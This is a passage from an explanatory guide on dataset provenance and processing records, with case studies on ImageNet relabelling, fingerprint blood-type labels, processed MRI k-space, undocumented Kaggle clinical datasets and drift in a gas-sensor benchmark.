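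They then estimated how classifiers would have performed if the true frequencies had matched. Before any correction, the average drop in accuracy was 11.7 points (±1.0). Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the drop to 5.7 points, but even 40 votes contain some noise. A standard correction, which repeats the calculation with one worker left out at a time, reduced it to 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 (±1.5), so about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from the noisy matching. The 3.6 estimate depends on the form of the model, though they found that varying the number of parameters made little difference.

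The original votes supported the same explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the formula would suggest. When they matched images using five of the votes and checked the result with the rest, those five votes overstated the selection frequency by two to three points. Neither test would have been possible if Recht and colleagues had kept only the final list of images.

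The new images were harder, mostly because of a labelling condition that nobody had modelled. Anyone comparing the two test scores without knowing this could have mistaken the whole drop for a failure to cope with new photographs. Recht and colleagues had recorded the condition by stating how many workers judged each image. Another team was able to find the mistake from that record, although the record hadn't prevented it.

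The new votes also show how much labelling conditions can matter for identical images. The average selection frequency of the original photographs was 71% in the first experiment and 85% in the second. For the second, Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 95% of their past tasks approved, paid about twice as much, and changed the mix of images in each grid. They think these changes explain the difference, but did not test them one at a time. Without these details, a user comparing the two frequencies might conclude that the photographs had become clearer.

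The remaining 3.6 points have several possible causes. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the model leaves out. Workers may also have judged images by somewhat different criteria in the later experiment than when ImageNet was made. The original images had passed both sets of criteria, but the new ones had passed only the later set. Engstrom and colleagues write that this is difficult to study "without more knowledge of both experiments". Dated instructions and a description of the annotators would supply that knowledge.

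### Blood types that nobody measured

Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (November 2026) described a case in which the labels, unlike ImageNet's, seem to have had no known source. More than a dozen papers since 2023 had reported that AI could predict a person's blood type from a fingerprint. They used datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing platform.

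Lars Kooijman, an engineer, and Stephanie Summersby, a psychologist, traced the images to a collection published for research in *Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset* (Shehu, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues, 2018). It contains 6,000 fingerprints from 600 people, with labels for gender, hand and finger. *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄* (自由時報, Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, 2026) reports that Kooijman and Summersby compared checksums of the image files and found more than 6,000 exact matches. Vasile Palade, one of the collection's creators, confirmed that the team had never recorded blood types.

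Some of the Kaggle labels apparently came from a clustering program, which sorts images into groups by similarity. Someone seems to have made eight groups and named them after the eight common blood types. Some file names still contained the word "Cluster". Clustering would explain how some papers reached accuracies above 90%, because a program can learn to reproduce labels that another program computed from the images. A test set does not reveal the error, because its labels come from the same clusters.

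An entry for the source of the labels would have had to name a blood test and who carried it out. An honest maker of the Kaggle datasets could only have written "clusters of similar images" or "unknown", and researchers who read either answer would have known not to use the labels as blood types. If the maker had invented a laboratory, a reader could have asked it for confirmation. The papers' reviewers could also have asked who had tested the blood. Sanivarapu Prasanth Vaidya, a lead author of one of the papers, acknowledged that the team had neither collected the fingerprints nor tested anyone's blood, according to 自由時報. Vaidya said the team had used the data "in good faith" and did not know about the problem.

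Papers with invented labels cannot provide evidence of a link between fingerprints and blood type. Phelan (2026), in *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data*, cites a study of 224 people with actual blood tests, which found no correlation between blood type and fingerprint pattern, though this does not rule out a subtler link.

Kooijman and Summersby have called for the papers to be retracted, and Kaggle has removed seven of the datasets. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that an investigation "is underway". The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published several of the papers in conference proceedings, said it was evaluating them. Neither publisher had announced a decision by late November 2026.

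## Recording the processing, and when data may be called raw

In the blood-type datasets, someone attached new labels to unchanged fingerprints. Measurements themselves can also change between the instrument and the published file, and calling them "raw" can hide this from users. The clearest case is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where undeclared processing could cut a method's measured error by more than 40% without improving the method.

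### Raw from which point

The datasheet template has a question about whether the makers saved the "raw" data, but a "yes" means little unless the datasheet also states which stage of processing they count as raw. The carbon monoxide sensor in the earlier specimen entry gives a reading every second, and the logger stores the average for each minute. The laboratory can honestly call these averages raw because it has not altered them. But a user who wants to know how fast the sensor reacts to a leak needs the reading from each second, so for that user the averages are already processed.

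Which data count as raw also depends on the task. An MRI image is raw data for someone who trains a program to outline cartilage, but it is the final output for someone who develops new ways to compute such images. The term is now used so loosely that *Deep-learning-based image reconstruction with limited data* uses "synthetic raw data" for data generated by a neural network.

Dataset makers can avoid the ambiguity by naming the starting point. They might write "one-minute averages as the logger stored them" or "coil signals as the scanner exported them, with skipped points left empty".

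### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner's receiving coils pick up radio signals from the body, and the picture is computed from them. Each number the scanner records describes how much of one striped pattern the picture contains. The grid of these numbers is called *k-space*. Numbers near the centre describe broad stripes, which make up the overall light and dark areas, while numbers near the edge describe narrow stripes, which make up the fine detail. A calculation called the Fourier transform turns a picture into k-space, and its inverse turns k-space back into a picture.

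If a picture has only two pixels, with brightnesses 3 and 1, its k-space consists of their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. The brightnesses can be recovered as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. If the scanner measures only the sum, the pixels could be 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or any other pair that adds up to 4.

A full scan is slow because the scanner collects k-space piece by piece. *Undersampling* saves time by skipping points, and measuring one point in four gives an *acceleration factor* of 4. *Reconstruction* means calculating a picture from the measurements. Many pictures fit an incomplete set of measurements, so a reconstruction method then needs an additional assumption, for example that the picture has a compact description.

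Researchers usually test such methods on scans with complete k-space data. They delete most of the points, reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare it with the image from the complete data. Few public databases contain the necessary k-space data. According to *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* (2026), nearly all clinical sites discard k-space data and keep only the finished images.

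### How finished images become "measurements"

Many databases offer finished images published for purposes other than reconstruction, such as outlining organs. Because the Fourier transform works in both directions, a researcher can download an image and compute a complete k-space from it. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed that this computed k-space can make reconstruction methods look much better than they are, because scanners and databases process the images before anyone downloads them.

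Many commercial scanners surround the measured k-space with zeros before they compute the image. This *zero padding* produces a larger, smoother image without new detail. Twofold padding, often the default, turns a measured grid of 256 × 256 points into one of 512 × 512.

The scanner's software then combines the pictures from the different coils. Each pixel in these pictures is a complex number, with a size (magnitude) and an angle (phase). The software squares the magnitudes, adds them and takes the square root. If two coils give 3 and 4, or −3 and 4, the combined pixel is 5 either way, so nobody can recover the phase from the result. Finally, some databases store the pictures with JPEG compression, which discards fine patterns that people hardly notice. Medical DICOM files can also contain JPEG-compressed pictures.

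Losing the phase makes reconstruction easier because the k-space of an image without phase is symmetrical. Each point determines the one opposite it, so about half the points are enough to compute the whole image.

When someone computes k-space from the finished image, the zero-padded border no longer contains zeros, because combining the coils has spread some artificial signal into it. The grid looks complete, although the true data fill only the central 256 × 256 points.

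Suppose a researcher keeps about 44,600 points, 17% of the 512 × 512 grid, and reports a sixfold acceleration. MRI researchers often use *variable-density sampling*, which takes more points near the centre of k-space, because modern reconstruction methods can more easily remove the image errors it leaves. After padding, all the true data are also in the centre. Shimron and colleagues calculated how much of the true data such sampling covers.

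| Sampling | Samples among the 65,536 true points | Share of true points | Actual acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11,100 | 17% | about 6 |
| Weak variable density | 15,700 | 24% | 4.1 |
| Strong variable density | 24,900 | 38% | 2.6 |

With strong variable-density sampling, more than half of the samples fall in the quarter of the grid that holds the true data. To get the same information from a patient, a scanner would have to measure 38% of its points, so the scan would take more than twice as long as the reported factor suggests.

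### Better scores from processed data

To measure the effect on results, Shimron and colleagues themselves processed data from fastMRI, a public collection that includes measured k-space. They tested three reconstruction methods. *Compressed sensing* selects an image that fits the measurements and has a compact description. *Dictionary learning* builds the image from small patches that it derives from the same scan. What they call *deep learning* uses a neural network trained on other scans.

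They tuned, trained and tested each method separately on every version of the data, so that no version benefited from better settings. Their results section gives 2,971 images per version, but their methods section lists 1,427 training images and 122 test images for the same statistics, so it is unclear which images went into the results.

The table shows the normalised root-mean-square error, which measures how much the pixel values of the reconstructed picture differ from those of the reference picture. The acceleration factor was 4.

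| Method | Weak variable density, unpadded and padded | Strong variable density, unpadded and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 0.0131, 0.0098 (−26%) | 0.0119, 0.0079 (−34%) |
| Dictionary learning | 0.0167, 0.0106 (−37%) | 0.0138, 0.0080 (−42%) |
| Deep learning | 0.0131, 0.0081 (−38%) | 0.0114, 0.0068 (−41%) |

Twofold padding thus reduced the error by 26–42%, only because the samples covered more of the true data.

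JPEG compression had a similar effect. At the default quality, the neural network's error on one example was 30% lower than without compression, although the two reconstructions looked alike. With stronger compression, the pictures became visibly worse while the measured error kept falling. Compression makes a picture's description more compact, which suits all three methods. In their abstract, Shimron and colleagues report artificial improvements of up to 48%, but their table contains one larger figure, 67%, for compressed sensing with the strongest compression and an acceleration factor of 2.

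The error measure misses the damage because both pictures in the comparison come from the same processed data. Let x be the unprocessed picture, r the processed picture that serves as the reference, and x̂ the reconstruction. Then

x̂ − x = (x̂ − r) + (r − x).

A researcher who has only the processed picture can calculate a method's error against that picture, but not against the original. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 before compression and 96 afterwards, and the method reconstructs it as 97. The measured error is 1, but the reconstructed value is 3 away from the original.

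In a hospital, a network trained on processed data would have to work with unprocessed measurements. When Shimron and colleagues tested this, performance fell by up to 47%, with the largest drop for a network trained on data with twofold padding. Images of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, became blurred, and some fine details almost vanished. The processing had created a dataset shift between the laboratory and the hospital. The laboratory's test set could not reveal this shift because it had gone through the same processing as the training data.

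Some researchers consider processed data good enough for comparing methods, since every method gets the same advantage. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be useful, but object that people also compare acceleration factors across papers. A team that works with measured k-space may struggle to publish an honest result if it looks poor next to an inflated tenfold acceleration.

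Their figures suggest the further objection that the processing does not help all the methods equally. With weak variable-density sampling, compressed sensing and the neural network had equal errors on unpadded data, but the network's error was 17% lower on padded data. JPEG compression reversed a ranking at an acceleration factor of 2, where the network had the lower error on uncompressed data (0.0064 against 0.0091) but the higher error on the most compressed data (0.0036 against 0.0030).

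The unpadded, uncompressed data in these experiments were not raw either, because Shimron and colleagues used combined magnitude images in every version. Their results therefore leave out any advantage that comes from discarding the phase. In *MRBench*, Xu, Gatidis and Küstner (2026) tested the effect of discarding it on three newer models, using heart scans from 65 patients. Each model reconstructed images from the measured k-space and from k-space computed from magnitude images. All three scored higher with the computed k-space, and RAM, a general-purpose model, improved the most. Xu and colleagues could not establish why. The task may be easier without the phase, or the developers may have trained the models on similarly processed data. Better documentation of the training data would help decide between these explanations.

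### Who is at fault

Shimron and colleagues call the publication of such results an "implicit data crime". The name comes from the *inverse crime*, in which researchers test a method on simulated data made with the same mathematical model that the method uses. The crime is "implicit" because the researchers are usually unaware of the problem. The makers of the databases have often done nothing wrong, because they published images and described them as images. The error occurs when someone else treats k-space computed from those images as measurements.

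It is unclear how many papers are affected. Shimron and colleagues saw signs of zero padding in images from two widely used databases, IXI and the Human Connectome Project, and noticed the practice increasingly often when they reviewed papers, but they did not count cases. They also cite a figure that 73.3% of websites contain JPEG images, which is weak evidence about medical databases. Three years later, *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) still listed tests on magnitude-only, coil-combined or compressed images among the field's common problems.

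Computing k-space from images can be legitimate if the researchers declare it. *Robustness of breast lesion segmentation under MRI undersampling* (2026) creates a "synthetic" version of a breast scan dataset to find out how much a model gains from measured k-space. The paper also computes k-space from MAMA-MIA, a second collection that contains only images, and lists the operations in order. The researchers resampled the images to a resolution of 1 mm, subtracted the image taken before contrast injection from a later one, padded or cropped the result to 384 × 384 pixels, faded out the padded borders and applied the Fourier transform. Readers can use this list to judge which conclusions the data will support.

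### Points that software filled in

A file can also mix k-space values that the scanner measured with values that software calculated. Most clinical scans use *parallel imaging*, in which several coils are placed around the body. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue near it, and software uses these differences to calculate the points that the scanner skipped. A common setting halves the number of measured points. If dataset makers publish k-space after software has filled the gaps, it looks as if the scanner measured every point.

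Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2024), in *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis*, studied what happens when researchers test methods on such data. They took complete k-space, deleted the points a clinical scanner would skip, and filled the gaps with SENSE, a standard parallel-imaging method. They then treated the result as complete, deleted points a second time, reconstructed the image with SENSE again, and compared it with the image from the filled-in data. They did this for simulated data, one newly scanned brain and brain images of 300 people from fastMRI, and in all three cases the error was unrealistically low compared with the same test on fully measured data. When the second deletion left exactly the same points as the first, the error could fall to zero.

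For example, suppose three neighbouring points have true values of 10, 13 and 14, the scanner skips the middle one, and the software fills the gap with 12, the average of the other two. A researcher who later tests the same rule by deleting the 12 will get 12 again, so the rule will look perfect even though it misses the true value by 1.

Most researchers would be suspicious of an error of zero. A partial overlap between the skipped points and the deleted ones is more likely to mislead them, because the error is lower than it should be but still believable.

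The same team later published a theory of the problem, *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (2026). It treats parallel imaging as interpolation, in which each missing value is a weighted sum of known ones. Let P be the set of points that the scanner measured, T the set that the researcher keeps for the test, and F the full grid. W(A, B) stands for the weights that give the values on B from those on A, and y for the measured values. The test then reports the error

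ΔWᵀy, where ΔW = W(P, T) W(T, F) − W(P, F).

The first term describes the route through the researcher's test points, and the second describes the direct route from the measurements to the full grid. If the scanner measured every point (P = F), the direct route leaves the data unchanged, and the formula gives the real reconstruction error. If the researcher keeps exactly the measured points (P = T), the two routes are the same and the formula gives an error of zero, apart from small effects of the settings that stabilise the calculation.

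Frenklak and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the reported error at each point of k-space. This limit is the overall signal strength multiplied by a factor that depends only on the two sampling patterns and the coil sensitivities. In principle, someone could therefore predict where a test will be biased without looking at any patient's scan.

They tested this in a simulation of a small object, with 32 × 32 points and four coils. They compared complete data with data in which the scanner had skipped every second point and the gaps had been filled in. The researcher then kept one point in three from each. The predicted limit varied across k-space much as the actual error did, and was slightly lower for the filled-in data. The bias may be small when the scanner's and the researcher's sampling patterns differ and the scan has little noise, as in this simulation.

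The theory does not yet cover most of the methods that researchers now test, because it applies to linear reconstruction and neural networks are nonlinear. The calculation also takes up to N⁶ steps for an N × N picture, so going from 32 to 320 points per side would make it about a million times longer.

### A dataset that declared its filling

SKM-TEA, a collection of knee scans from 155 patients at Stanford, is a public example of filled-in data that Frenklak and colleagues give in their 2024 study. In *SKM-TEA*, Desai, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) state that the scanner skipped points and that they filled these in with a method called ARC, and they give the software version. They add that they "considered" the result to be fully sampled. They also explain that the published "raw data" include zero padding and that users should delete points only within the region the scanner covered, and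 they supply ready-made patterns of points to keep.

Only around a fifth of the numbers in the "raw" files are measurements. The padding enlarged the grid from 416 to 512 points in one direction and doubled it in another, so the region the scanner covered makes up about 41% of the published grid. The scanner skipped roughly half of the points in this region.

Processing also affected the labels. The annotators outlined cartilage on the scanner's finished images, which the scanner had slightly warped to correct for imperfections in its magnetic field. These outlines did not fit the unwarped images that Desai and colleagues computed from k-space, so the team published a second set of outlines and explained which set belongs to which images. Without that explanation, a developer could have mistaken the mismatch for careless annotation.

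Later papers did not always repeat this information. *CAMP-Net* (2023) states that software synthesised the complete k-space from incomplete measurements, but the paragraph on the dataset in *CUTE-MRI* (2025) describes the data as "raw multi-coil k-space measurements" and does not mention the filling. Someone who knew SKM-TEA only from that paragraph would have no reason to suspect that the scanner had skipped any points. The makers of a dataset should therefore put such a statement in the files as well as in the original paper, because later papers may omit it.

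### Writing a processing history

Shimron and colleagues ask data publishers for a single description of all processing steps. A numbered list is the most practical form. For each step, it should give the operation, the program and version, the settings, and whether a user can undo the step. The list should start inside the instrument, as far as the makers know what happens there. An imaginary knee dataset might have the following history.

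| Step | Operation | Program and settings | Can a user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Scanner exports k-space from eight coils, on a 256 × 256 grid with every second line skipped | Scanner software 5.1 | Not applicable |
| 1 | Fill in the skipped lines | Parallel-imaging program 3.2, default settings | Yes, the file "measured" marks the original points |
| 2 | Pad with zeros to 512 × 512 | Own script, version 1.4 | Yes, by cropping to the centre |
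| 3 | Compute one picture per coil | Same script, inverse Fourier transform | Yes |
| 4 | Combine the coils into magnitudes | Same script, root of the sum of squares | No, the phase is lost |
| 5 | Divide each picture by its brightest pixel | Same script | Yes, the divisor is in the file "scale" |
| 6 | Compress as JPEG | Quality 75 | No |
| Unknown | Whether the scanner filtered the signals before exporting them | | |

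The makers of this dataset should add that the images after step 4 are unsuitable for testing reconstruction methods. They should also publish the data from before step 4, the first irreversible step. If they can't store every intermediate version, they should keep that one, because users can repeat all the later steps from it.

The processing steps need to be numbered because their order can change the values. Suppose noise makes two scans of an empty spot read +1 and −1. Averaging them and then taking the magnitude gives 0, but taking the magnitudes first and then averaging gives 1, so the empty spot appears to contain something.

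Even simple rescaling is worth recording, because it can make a model fail. RAM's software amplifies an input if its largest k-space value is below 0.025. When Xu and colleagues used brain scans from several coils, the largest value was 0.00437, and the software multiplied the data by about 229. After they combined the coils, the largest value was above the threshold, so the software did not amplify the data. The picture was still far too faint, and the reconstruction failed. The reconstruction worked once they multiplied the input by 200. They had to inspect the software to find the cause.

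The file that marks measured points in step 1 may be the most useful part of this record, because a program can read it. A researcher's software could avoid counting filled-in points as measurements, even if the researcher had never seen the datasheet. Data from other instruments can be marked in the same way. For example, a weather station that fills a gap in its temperature series by interpolation can mark those hours in a separate column.

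Processing histories also matter when people combine datasets. Oza, Whitlock and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ten simple rules for using public biological data for your research* that differences in processing can affect the results. Collections such as recount3 avoid this by applying the same processing to hundreds of thousands of human and mouse datasets on gene activity. For other datasets, Oza and colleagues advise users to consider reprocessing the data themselves, which is possible only if the makers have kept a version from early enough in the processing.

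### Traces of undeclared processing

If no processing history was recorded, the data may still contain signs of how they were processed. For MRI, a user can compute k-space from the images and display it on a logarithmic scale, since the centre is much brighter than the edge.

| Processing | Trace | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | A central rectangle in k-space with a much darker border | Crop k-space to the rectangle |
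| Loss of the phase | No negative or complex pixel values; k-space is symmetrical | Ask for an earlier version |
| Filling by parallel imaging | Regular stripes in k-space | Ask which points the scanner measured |
| JPEG compression | Faint edges every eight pixels | Ask for an earlier version |
| Conversion of rounded values | Regular gaps between the values | Ask for the original unit |

The stripes appear because calculated points differ slightly from measured ones. Frenklak and colleagues saw them in SKM-TEA and in their own simulations. If the scanner has also combined the coils, cropping a padded k-space restores the right grid but not the original data, because the phase is still missing.

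Processing also leaves traces in tables of numbers. If a thermometer records whole degrees Fahrenheit and someone converts them to Celsius, the file will contain 20.0, 20.6, 21.1 and 21.7 but never 20.3. Counts of gene activity normally start as whole numbers, so a fractional value such as 3.7 suggests that someone has corrected or normalised them. A negative value is stronger evidence, because some programs estimate fractional counts from the start.

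A user who finds such a trace and cannot get earlier data can estimate the effect of the processing by simulating the suspected steps, as Shimron and colleagues suggest. For MRI, the user takes a similar dataset with measured k-space, applies the padding or compression to a copy, and tests the method on both versions. If the error is 30% lower on the copy than on the original, the error measured on the suspect dataset is probably too low by a similar proportion. The user should report both the suspicion and the estimate.

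Data that show no traces of processing may still have been processed. For example, shrinking a JPEG picture can remove its block edges. New methods can also remove a trace altogether. *Phase-map synthesis from magnitude-only MR images using conditional score-based diffusion models* trains a model to generate a realistic phase for images that have lost theirs, to produce more training data. K-space computed from images with a generated phase is no longer symmetrical, so users can learn that no scanner measured it only if the makers have recorded this.

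## Checking a dataset made by someone else

Even unprocessed data can be misleading, because the records may not come from real patients or the order of recording may reveal the labels. Checking the origin first makes sense because it takes less work than testing the data, and a dataset of unknown origin may not be worth testing further.

### Origin

A user needs to know who collected the data, when, where, why and how. They should be able to find this in a few minutes in the datasheet or the paper that introduced the dataset. For a table of blood pressures, the information might be the name of a hospital, the dates of the visits, the purpose of the original study and the type of cuff the nurses used.

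Medical researchers have a standard list of such facts. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) lists 27 items to report in any paper that develops or tests a model for predicting a patient's diagnosis or future health. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) used nine of these items to assess two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. It found no information on when, where, why or how either dataset was collected. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson works.

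A hospital could publish real records with a careless description, so a score of zero does not prove that someone invented the data. But the tables also looked suspicious. *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values.

Real clinical data usually have gaps. If each of ten measurements is missing for 3% of patients, and the gaps are unrelated, only 74% of patients will have a complete record. A table with hardly any gaps may still be genuine, because someone may have deleted the incomplete rows or filled in the missing values, but the makers should have said so.

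Identifying duplicates takes judgement too, because two patients can easily have the same age, sex and smoking status. They are much less likely to also share a blood glucose reading to two decimal places. Duplicates inflate test scores. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training, and a test row has one exact copy elsewhere in the table, there is about an 80% chance that the model was trained on that copy and its label.

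Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models from these two datasets. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) reports that the studies came from 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. Developers had built another 11 models into tools for computers or phones, and two of these tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online.

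The evidence of clinical use seems to come mainly from the papers themselves. Retraction Watch mentions one article about a model intended for a hospital in Indonesia, another claiming that its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors were introducing their model at a local heart clinic. Nobody has established how many patients the models affected, or whether any were harmed.

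Several papers did name a source for the stroke data, but not the same one. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers and another to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. At most one of these accounts can be right. A user should therefore trace the data back to the people who collected them rather than rely on a paper that only reused them. Review articles make this harder. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on the study, told Retraction Watch that reviews have a "laundering effect", because few people who read them check the original data.

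### Retractions, and a defence based on popularity

Journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. In the *Retraction Note* on Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), the editors of *Scientific Reports* wrote that they had lost confidence in the results because the authors could give no further information about the origin or accuracy of the stroke data. All five authors disagreed with the retraction. The *Retraction Note* on Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) records that both authors disagreed, and the *Retraction Note* on El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) lists two authors who agreed and three who did not.

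The editors expected the authors to be able to support the data, and did not claim to have shown that the data were false. This is a reasonable rule for research that may influence treatment. But it also means researchers can lose a paper because a stranger who uploaded a file left something out, which is a good reason to check a dataset's origin before starting work.

One of Hassan's co-authors had defended the dataset on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, by citing 25 other articles that used it and calling it "a commonly accepted resource". Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that researchers justified using the stroke dataset in a July 2026 preprint because it was "widely adopted", with more than 100 articles using it. They took that figure from Gibson and Barnett's research, which had warned people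 not to use the dataset.

Popularity is a fair reason to choose a dataset if people use it only to compare algorithms, since everyone then works with the same table, but it isn't evidence that the table describes real patients. All the studies that used the stroke dataset drew on a single file, so the file's accuracy can't be judged from how many studies used it.

A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on its users to describe their data and its provenance, and that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" there but not meant as primary evidence for medical research. Kaggle also said that the two datasets did not break its terms of service. This policy is consistent, but it helps users little if the uploader has not stated whether the data are synthetic. When Gibson raised the problem, a Kaggle representative said that the company was working on better ways to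 highlight synthetic data.

### Photographs of strokes that were something else

Kaggle did remove a third dataset in July 2026, though for a different reason. The collection was supposed to contain photographs of 1,024 different people whose faces drooped after a stroke. Barnett and Gibson found repeated images, children, and several film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Many of the other photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Researchers had used the collection in a paper on real-time stroke detection, which *Scientific Reports* published in December 2025 and retracted on 29 June 2026.

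Barnett first told Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but this had no effect. He then used a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture on the web, and matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal made a copyright complaint, and Kaggle took the dataset down.

The dataset's page now shows only an error message, so someone who downloaded the photographs earlier or finds another copy cannot learn from the page that anything was wrong with them. A short notice in place of the files would be more useful.

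A user can repeat Barnett's search on a small sample. If 10% of the images in a dataset come from elsewhere on the web, and the search engine can find them, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Comparing checksums is a faster way to find exact copies of files from a known collection, as in the fingerprint case.

It is unclear how common such datasets are. Gibson found the stroke and diabetes tables while looking for data for a doctorate and investigated them because they seemed odd, so they are not a representative sample of the more than 550,000 datasets on Kaggle. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another flawed Kaggle dataset that reached the medical literature, and suggests enforced provenance systems as a remedy. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets, which should give a better idea of how common the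 problem is.

### When the origin stays unknown

A user who cannot establish a dataset's origin can still say so and limit the conclusions. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) uses a public table of 1,000 records. The paper states that it could not be confirmed whether the records came from real patients, from a program that imitated real patients, or from pure simulation, and it treats the table only as a benchmark for methods. This caution seems justified, because the table includes markers for cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell disease and cancer, an unusual set of tests for one person. The model's accuracy on this table should not be taken as an estimate of its accuracy in a clinic.

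Another option is to rebuild the dataset from the parts whose origin is known. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) first used a dataset combined from three collections of eye photographs. When that dataset failed a provenance audit, the researchers rebuilt it, retrained their models and reported both sets of results, so readers can see how much the scores depended on the faulty version.

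### The wind-tunnel benchmark

A dataset of known origin can still have a fault in its timing. In 2013 Alexander Vergara and colleagues published recordings of ten gases in a wind tunnel, including ammonia, methane, carbon monoxide and toluene. They placed nine modules across the tunnel, each with eight metal oxide sensors, for 72 sensors in all. They recorded each gas 20 times at every combination of six distances from the source, three wind speeds and five sensor heater voltages, making 18,000 recordings over 16 months.

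Each recording lasted 260 seconds. Gas flowed into the tunnel from second 20 to second 200, and a fan cleared the air for two minutes before and after each recording. The first 20 seconds therefore show the sensors in clean air and should contain no information about the gas that follows.

Vergara and colleagues wrote that they repeated the procedure for each gas, position, temperature and wind speed "in a random order and up until all pairs were covered". A reader could easily think they picked a gas at random before each recording, which would have largely protected the benchmark against drift.

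Dennler and colleagues checked the data by plotting the recording times, which are in the file names, separately for each gas. The gases had been recorded in distinct batches, often several weeks apart. The batches of different gases seldom overlapped, and the gas never alternated from one recording to the next. Position, wind speed and heater voltage also changed in sequence rather than at random.

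The sensors' average reading in clean air also jumped between recording sessions and sometimes drifted within them. The drift was strongest near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated, which suggests that exposure to the gases had altered the sensors. Each gas was recorded on its own dates, so one could infer the date, and therefore the gas, from the clean-air reading.

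### Recognising a gas before its release

To measure how much the clean-air signal revealed, Dennler and colleagues cut the recordings into 0.1-second windows. For each window, they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier with flat boundaries between classes, on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this ten times. Their main analysis used one module, one wind speed and one heater voltage, and left out a noisy sensor.

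In the first 0.1 seconds, 20 seconds before the gas entered the tunnel, the classifier identified the right gas in 94.3% of the test recordings. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

The usual remedy for a drifting baseline is to subtract it. Dennler and colleagues subtracted each recording's average over the first 0.1 seconds, which necessarily reduced the classifier's accuracy in that window to chance. But by 5 seconds, while the air was still clean, the classifier was again clearly better than chance.

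A simple formula shows why subtraction was not enough. Let recording i have a starting level bᵢ, a slow slope sᵢ and a response to the gas gᵢ(t), so that the reading at time t is

xᵢ(t) = bᵢ + sᵢt + gᵢ(t).

In clean air gᵢ(t) is zero, so subtracting the first reading removes bᵢ but leaves sᵢt. Suppose a sensor's resistance rises by 0.02 kilohms a second in the methane sessions and falls by 0.01 in the ammonia sessions. After 5 seconds the corrected readings are +0.10 and −0.05 kilohms, so a classifier can tell the two kinds of session apart from clean-air readings alone. Nonlinear drift has the same effect whenever its shape differs between sessions.

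Dennler and colleagues then looked for the part of the dataset with the least drift. They switched to a more stable module, dropped the sensor that had drifted most, and chose methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara and colleagues had recorded close together in time.

| Data | Chance | Before the gas | After the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw | 10% | 94.3% in the first 0.1 s | 100% from 40 s |
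| Ten gases, baseline subtracted | 10% | 10% at the start, clearly higher by 5 s | Nearly 100% from 40 s |
| Three gases, raw | 33% | About 75% | Hardly any change |
| Three gases, baseline subtracted | 33% | Slightly above 33% | Slightly above 60% |

Only the last row looks like a sound experiment, since accuracy is near chance in clean air and rises once the gas arrives. The third row is perhaps the strangest, because the classifier did about equally well with and without gas in the tunnel.

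The fall from 100% to about 60% is large, especially since three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten, but it probably overstates the effect of drift. The more stable module stood to one side of the main stream of gas, so its sensors may also have had less gas to detect. A classifier that used the whole recording instead of 0.1 seconds might do better. The 60% is a result for one simple method under difficult conditions, and the true accuracy of gas recognition in this tunnel remains unknown.

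Other uses of the dataset are unaffected. Several teams have used it to estimate the distance to the gas source from the rapid fluctuations that turbulence causes, and these fluctuations depend little on which gas is in the tunnel.

Vergara and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the raw readings, including the 20 seconds of clean air, and the time of every recording, which made the fault visible. Dennler and colleagues note that many teams in the field share only derived features. If this dataset had contained only the peak response of each sensor, nobody could have run the test on clean air. The recording times were needed to explain the test's result. Jordi Fonollosa, one of the dataset's creators, also co-authored the analysis that exposed the problem.

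### The papers that used it

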